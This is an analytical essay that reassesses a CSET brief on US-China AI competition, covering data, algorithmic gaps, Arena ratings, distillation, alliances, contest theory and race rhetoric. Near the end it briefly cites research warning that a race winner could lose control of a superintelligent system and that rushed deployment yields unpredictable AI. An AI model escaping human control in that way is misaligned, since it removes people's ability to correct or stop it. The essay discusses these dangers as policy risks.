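Imbrie and colleagues found that neither China nor the United States had a general advantage in data. China had more than 800 million mobile internet users and apps such as WeChat that record users' lives in unusual detail. American companies had users in more countries, more data from businesses and more cloud storage. Imbrie and colleagues considered an estimate that China would hold up to 30 percent of the world's data by 2030 crude, because the value of data depends on whether they suit the task and are accessible.

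This judgement has held up well, partly because the most important AI models now learn mainly from text, which few people anticipated in January 2020. Much of that text is on the public web, where developers in both countries can collect it. Records of what people buy on WeChat are valuable for recommending products but do little to teach a model mathematics or programming.

Data quality has also turned out to matter a lot. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an American model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, performs comparably on several benchmarks. Stanford HAI credits this to careful selection of its training data, including removing duplicates. A country with twice as much raw text as another would gain little from the extra text if its developers filtered it badly.

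The brief also recommended watching synthetic data, which AI systems generate, as a way to reduce reliance on huge datasets. One set of projections suggests that developers will run out of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Mixing real and synthetic text can speed up the first stage of training five- to tenfold, but the finished model is no better than one trained on real text. Models trained on synthetic text alone have done well only when they were small or had narrow tasks. The two countries' data still cannot be compared directly, because leading American developers no longer disclose the size of their training sets.

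### Algorithms and the gap between the best models

The brief argued that neither country could keep an algorithmic advance to itself for long, because AI researchers share their methods and software. That premise is much weaker now. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 came without their training code and only four had fully open code. In 2020, the two groups were about the same size.

Secrecy does not seem to have left Chinese models far behind. Stanford HAI concludes that the gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed", mainly on the evidence of Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The AI Index describes this as an American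 lead of 2.7 percent.

That percentage is meaningless, because the ratings have no natural zero. Subtract 1,000 points from every model and Arena's predictions stay exactly the same, but the lead becomes 39 points out of 464, or 8.4 percent. Only the difference between two ratings carries information. On the usual 400-point scale, a model that leads by *d* points should win this share of votes, leaving ties aside:

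1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With *d* = 39, people should prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. In February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 trailed the best American model by five points, the figure was just under 51 percent. GPT-4's 174-point lead over the best open-weight model in May 2023 corresponds to 73 percent.

A 56 percent preference is a small lead, but it doesn't show that the models are nearly equal at hard work, because two models that both answer an easy question correctly will split the votes even if one is much better at research mathematics. Developers may also be able to tune their models to Arena voters or try several versions before showing one publicly.

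Measuring the gap as a length of time avoids some of these problems. This means taking a model's score on a set of benchmarks and finding out when a leading model first reached that score.

| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones, general capability (Epoch AI) | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, general capability (Epoch AI) | from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
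| Open-weight models behind closed ones, cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Best Chinese open-weight model behind closed ones, general capability (Raschka) | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |

The last estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The Chinese model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 64 days before Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and the lag then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. The lag was 52 days if counted to October 23, when Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a paid service (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). All these figures leave out unreleased models that companies use internally, so the true American lead may be longer.

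The gap depends on which skill is measured as well as when. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry tested GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that was then the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. Governments worried about cyberattacks should pay more attention to the 6-7 month estimate than to a general average.

The same comparison also suggests that being American is not enough. The best open-weight model from the United States, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on December 3, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi. Chinese companies have practical reasons to publish their weights. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because it had too little computing power to serve them. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model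 on their own machines.

Whether the brief was right about algorithms depends on what "durable" means. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and a three-year lead is durable in one sense. But American developers also have several times as much computing power, which could explain why Chinese models lag by a few months even if Chinese methods are just as good. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* credits Moonshot with competing against Anthropic and OpenAI on far fewer resources. As Imbrie and colleagues expected, better algorithms alone have evidently not kept China from following the United States.

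### The dispute over distillation

American officials say distillation also helps China keep up. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects its answers and trains a second model to produce similar ones. The developer gets some of the benefit of the expensive research behind the strong model without knowing how that model works. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies in September 2026 of doing this on an "industrial scale".

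Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended it as standard practice. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

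A steady lag of a few months could come from learning from each new American model after its release, or from having capable developers but fewer chips. Some of the evidence is hard to explain by copying alone. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored it above three of the four leading American models, and imitation alone does little to help a model surpass the one it imitates. DeepSeek also trained R1 with its own method, GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same problem, a set of rules scores them, and training favours the answers that did better than the rest of the group. This removes the need for a second model to judge each answer.

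Cutting off access would be a clearer test. If American companies blocked large-scale distillation and Chinese models then fell a year or more behind, the US official would have been largely right. The brief's prediction would also have come true for a different reason than Imbrie and colleagues gave, since they expected algorithms to spread through open papers and free software. American companies have closed much of that route, but they still sell answers from their best models to the public, and competitors can learn from those answers too.

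## Alliances and the argument against a space race

The brief bases its views of both algorithms and the wider AI competition on the idea that methods spread. Imbrie and colleagues predict that progress in AI "will look less like the space race". They argue that breakthroughs rarely happen in single moments. The advances of the 2010s followed decades of refinement to deep learning, and they expect further progress to depend on research environments in which government, industry and universities strengthen one another.

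The space race had a clear end point, and one government on each side paid for nearly all of it. AI has no such end point, and a country that gets a good model six months late can still use it to write software or read X-rays. But AI's cost is now closer to the moon programme's than it was in 2020. Private investment in American AI in 2025 alone was nearly as much as the whole Apollo programme cost at today's prices.

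### Why falling behind discourages effort

An endnote to the sentence about the space race lists three academic papers on contests without explaining them. One of them, Konrad's *Dynamic Contests and the Discouragement Effect* (2012), finds that in races, tugs-of-war and elimination tournaments, a competitor who falls behind has less to gain from effort and so tries less hard. The leader can then ease off too.

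A laggard with a 10 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100 would win 10 on average, so spending more than 10 makes no sense. A leader who knows this has little reason to spend heavily either.

A best-of-three contest shows the effect at work. Suppose that a player's chance of winning a round equals that player's share of the money both spend on it, and that the first to win two rounds gets the 100. If both players calculate correctly, they spend these amounts:

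| Score before the round | Leader | Laggard | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 32.8 |
| 1–0 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 18.8 |
| 1–1 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The numbers come from working backwards. At 1–1, each player spends 25 for an even chance of winning 100, which leaves an expected profit of 25. At 1–0, the laggard can therefore gain only a position worth 25, while the leader stands to lose 75. With three times as much at stake, the leader spends three times as much and wins the round three times out of four.

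Spending is lowest when one player is ahead and highest when they are level with one round to go. This is in some tension with the brief, which concluded that neither country had a clear lead. If the theory applied directly to AI, competition would be more intense near parity than with a large American lead.

There are good reasons not to apply it so directly. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), a laboratory experiment, found that head starts discouraged spending less than the theory predicts, and only when they were fairly large. Players who had already spent a lot also tended to spend more, especially if they were behind. Drugov and Ryvkin show that inequality between competitors can raise or lower total effort, depending on the type of contest. The example also assumes that the loser gets nothing. China has kept spending on chips despite being far behind, which makes sense if second-best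 chips are still worth having.

### Openness and allies

Imbrie and colleagues think an open world favours the United States. Washington can't simply direct American companies and academics, so it has to win their cooperation, and the country draws much of its talent from abroad. They think China would benefit from a world in which countries "turn inward", admit fewer foreign researchers and compete through appointed national champions. Beijing had already assigned fields to members of an AI "national team": self-driving vehicles to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek.

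Countries have turned inward since then. China has gained ground in researchers and models, but much of its progress in models came from companies outside that team. DeepSeek and Moonshot, both founded in 2023, won users abroad by publishing their models' weights. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to different models, four of the six most used models in April 2026 were Chinese, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. The leading American developers keep their weights and most of their methods secret. Openness seems to be an advantage, but Imbrie and colleagues were too ready to assume that the United States would be the country practising it.

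Imbrie and colleagues extend the same argument to alliances. They cite an estimate that the United States and its allies and partners account for two-thirds of the world's research and development spending. The United States alone accounted for about a quarter in 2017, so on these figures its allies and partners together spent more than it did. They also draw on international relations scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter's idea that the country with the most connections has a crucial advantage and can shape joint work without dominating it. The United States could use its position to fund research on reliable AI with its allies, share data, control chip supply chains and agree on standards.

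Some of the connections that make the United States central are with China. The brief cites a Tsinghua University estimate that almost 43 percent of AI research had involved international collaboration, and it describes ties between American and Chinese researchers as strong. Chinese investment in American AI companies rose from $1.5 million in 2010 to $514 million in 2017, then fell, partly because the US government tightened its reviews of foreign investment. China looked for other partners and planned 50 joint laboratories with countries in its Belt and Road infrastructure programme. Its leading universities formed an AI alliance with French ones, and it was building a shared data centre with Russia in Harbin.

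The brief warned that the United States was "frittering away a key asset" by creating doubt about its commitments to allies. That warning looks well founded after 2025. That April, President Trump announced tariffs of 20 percent on the European Union and 24 percent on Japan, and by the end of July both had agreed to 15 percent. In January 2026 he threatened eight European countries with new tariffs to press Denmark to sell Greenland, then dropped the threat within a week. One of the eight was the Netherlands, whose cooperation the United States needs to keep advanced chipmaking equipment out of China.

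Washington also signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain in September 2025, covering AI, quantum computing and other fields, and similar deals with Japan and South Korea in October. In December it launched Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for chips and minerals, with all three countries among its partners. But that same month it suspended the British deal in a dispute over trade barriers, including food standards and a digital tax. An ally that can lose a research agreement over such a dispute has reason to keep other options open.

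Europe has been looking for such options. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for large computing centres, and in November France and Germany held a summit in Berlin on digital sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology. China made its own offer in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. These events show that American allies have become less willing to rely on the United States. They don't measure how much researchers in different countries work together, and scientific ties can survive a tariff dispute.

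*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) objects to describing the world's AI capabilities as divided between two powers, and calls for more attention to what other countries want. The brief is open to this objection because it treats allies mostly as American assets. A French or Korean government may care more about its own AI industry than about whether the United States or China leads.

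### The arms-race warning and the aim of leadership

Imbrie and colleagues also warn of a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself look threatening to the other. Under that pressure, the United States and China might deploy AI systems without adequate safeguards, even though such systems can be brittle and unpredictable, and can interact with each other faster than people can follow. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) had already warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that a race, or even just describing AI development as one, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and increase the risk of conflict.

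Contest theory suggests that the country behind might be especially reckless. In the model in *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), the follower tries risky moves to catch up, however poor their average return, then gives up once the leader is far enough ahead. A military that was losing ground might, for example, deploy a weapon it had barely tested.

Arms races are usually measured by military spending, and *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that spending on AI was far too low for there to be one when the brief appeared. The Pentagon's AI budget request has since grown, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That is still only about 0.2 percent of American defence spending. The budget line probably leaves out a good deal of the AI available to the military, because armed forces can also use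 models that companies built for civilian customers.

The warning is hard to reconcile with the brief's aim of helping the United States "sustain leadership". Imbrie and colleagues reduce the conflict by defining leadership in research networks as shaping them rather than dominating them. But they also discuss using chip chokepoints to hamper China's technology industry, so their definition is unlikely to reassure Chinese officials.

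Something similar happened in the summer of 2025, when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan. The plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when it came out. A Chinese participant there complained that the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails, Transformer reports.

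CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* proposes a way to compete with less of this danger. The think tank, which works on relations between Europe and the United States, recommends speeding up American research and connecting it to innovation elsewhere, and argues that hindering opponents can weaken the United States too. This is close to the brief's position on openness. *AI and Arms Races* doesn't address the case for chip controls, which is that computing power is scarce and opponents without it slow down.

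### Counting the race in the news

Imbrie and three other CSET researchers later studied how people talk about AI. Their paper, *Mainframes*, covers more than 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. The researchers looked for descriptions of AI as a competition and sorted them by purpose: to explain the state of the world, to motivate a change or to criticise the idea of a race. Explanation was the most common purpose. The Americans who most often used the idea to motivate a change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. The share of AI articles that described a competition peaked in 2015.

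In a much larger follow-up, *Contending Frames* (2021), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then searched these for four ways of framing AI. For the competition frame, they counted articles in which a word such as "Sputnik", "battle" or "rivalry" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI.

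| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 |
|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 |
| World without work | 688 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 |
| Killer robots | 480 |

Competition was clearly the most common of the four, but it appeared in only about 1.4 percent of the articles on AI. The count also includes rivalry between companies, so it doesn't measure only how often articles described a race between countries. For example, it could include a software company's announcement that it would win the AI battle in customer service. Three press release distributors, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, account for 509 of the 1,702 occurrences.

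The 2021 study warns that general news outlets seemed to be converging on the competition frame, which could make it harder to cooperate on standards and safety testing. The data support this only weakly, since the frame's share of AI articles fell after 2015 and then levelled off. The earlier finding about who uses the idea to press for change is more informative, because a few senators and executives can influence policy far more than thousands of press releases.

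### Is China racing?

Some critics think the race is largely an American invention. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 warning about race rhetoric, claims in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that strong versions of the race story are "nearly exclusively promoted in the West". A note in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes this claim. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, is mainly between American companies, and that many who promote the idea of a race with China gain from it through investment or lighter regulation.

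One of his co-authors gives evidence for this in Transformer. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for spreading AI through the economy, doesn't mention AGI, and in its five-year plan of March 2026 the government promises only to "explore development paths" for it. The government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, though a serious state effort to build AGI would need to.

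The same article cites a WIRED report that traces the 2022 chip controls, a containment measure, partly to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Jason Matheny and Tarun Chhabra. Imbrie and colleagues thank both in the brief's acknowledgements.

This is strong evidence against the claim that Beijing is already in an all-out race to AGI, but weaker evidence against a looser race. China's 2017 plan set a date for becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they aim for AGI. A government can also change its aims much faster than its rivals can build data centres.

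That possibility is one reason others think the United States must win. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme to acquire AGI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that even if the two countries had equally good models, China could direct more talent and money to military uses, so democracies need better models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States to get clearly ahead and then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on the spread of superintelligence.

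People who see AI as a race still disagree about how to respond. Amodei wants tight chip controls to keep China behind. David Sacks, while White House AI adviser, defined winning as having the world run on American technology, and preferred that Chinese models run on American chips.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) is the most direct reply to the case for winning. It identifies three dangers in racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. First, the United States might lose. Second, the race might start a war. Both sides could expect to win, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and a country that feared for its nuclear deterrent might strike early. Third, whoever finished first might lose control of the system.

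The third danger is the strongest objection to Aschenbrenner's plan, which is of no use if the winner can't control what it has built. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States work on safety, both alone and with other countries, and avoid provoking a race that China doesn't yet seem set on. They don't conclude that the United States should ignore China.

### Could a short lead become decisive?

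AI that does AI research poses a different challenge to the brief's picture of slow, shared progress. Amadori and colleagues argue that once AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, human researchers will no longer limit the pace. Each improvement would speed up the next, and whoever reached that point first would pull away from everyone else.

Suppose a follower repeats every step the leader took, exactly four months later. The follower stays four months behind, however fast both of them go. But if AI makes research ten times faster, those four months contain as much progress as 40 months do now, which could be the difference between matching an opponent's cyberdefences and being helpless against its attacks. The delay grows only if the leader has something the follower lacks, such as the American advantage in computing power. Spying and copying would shorten the delay.

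The argument has become more pressing since 2020. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project expects AI to become able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

Asia Society replies that no company keeps a lead for long. Usage data from Cursor, a programming tool, show that the most popular model changed nearly every month in 2025. But these data cover only products on sale, and a decisive lead would probably appear first inside a company. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of firms that agree to slow down together, shows that the longer new capabilities stay hidden before release, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break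 the agreement.

If AI takes over most research, the value of the brief's advice would change, because foreign students and strong universities would matter less to the United States and computing power would matter more. The most important US allies would then be those that make chips and chipmaking equipment, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind in December 2026, so the gap between released models does not yet suggest a runaway lead. But if the forecast is right, a three-month lead will matter more in 2027 than in 2026.
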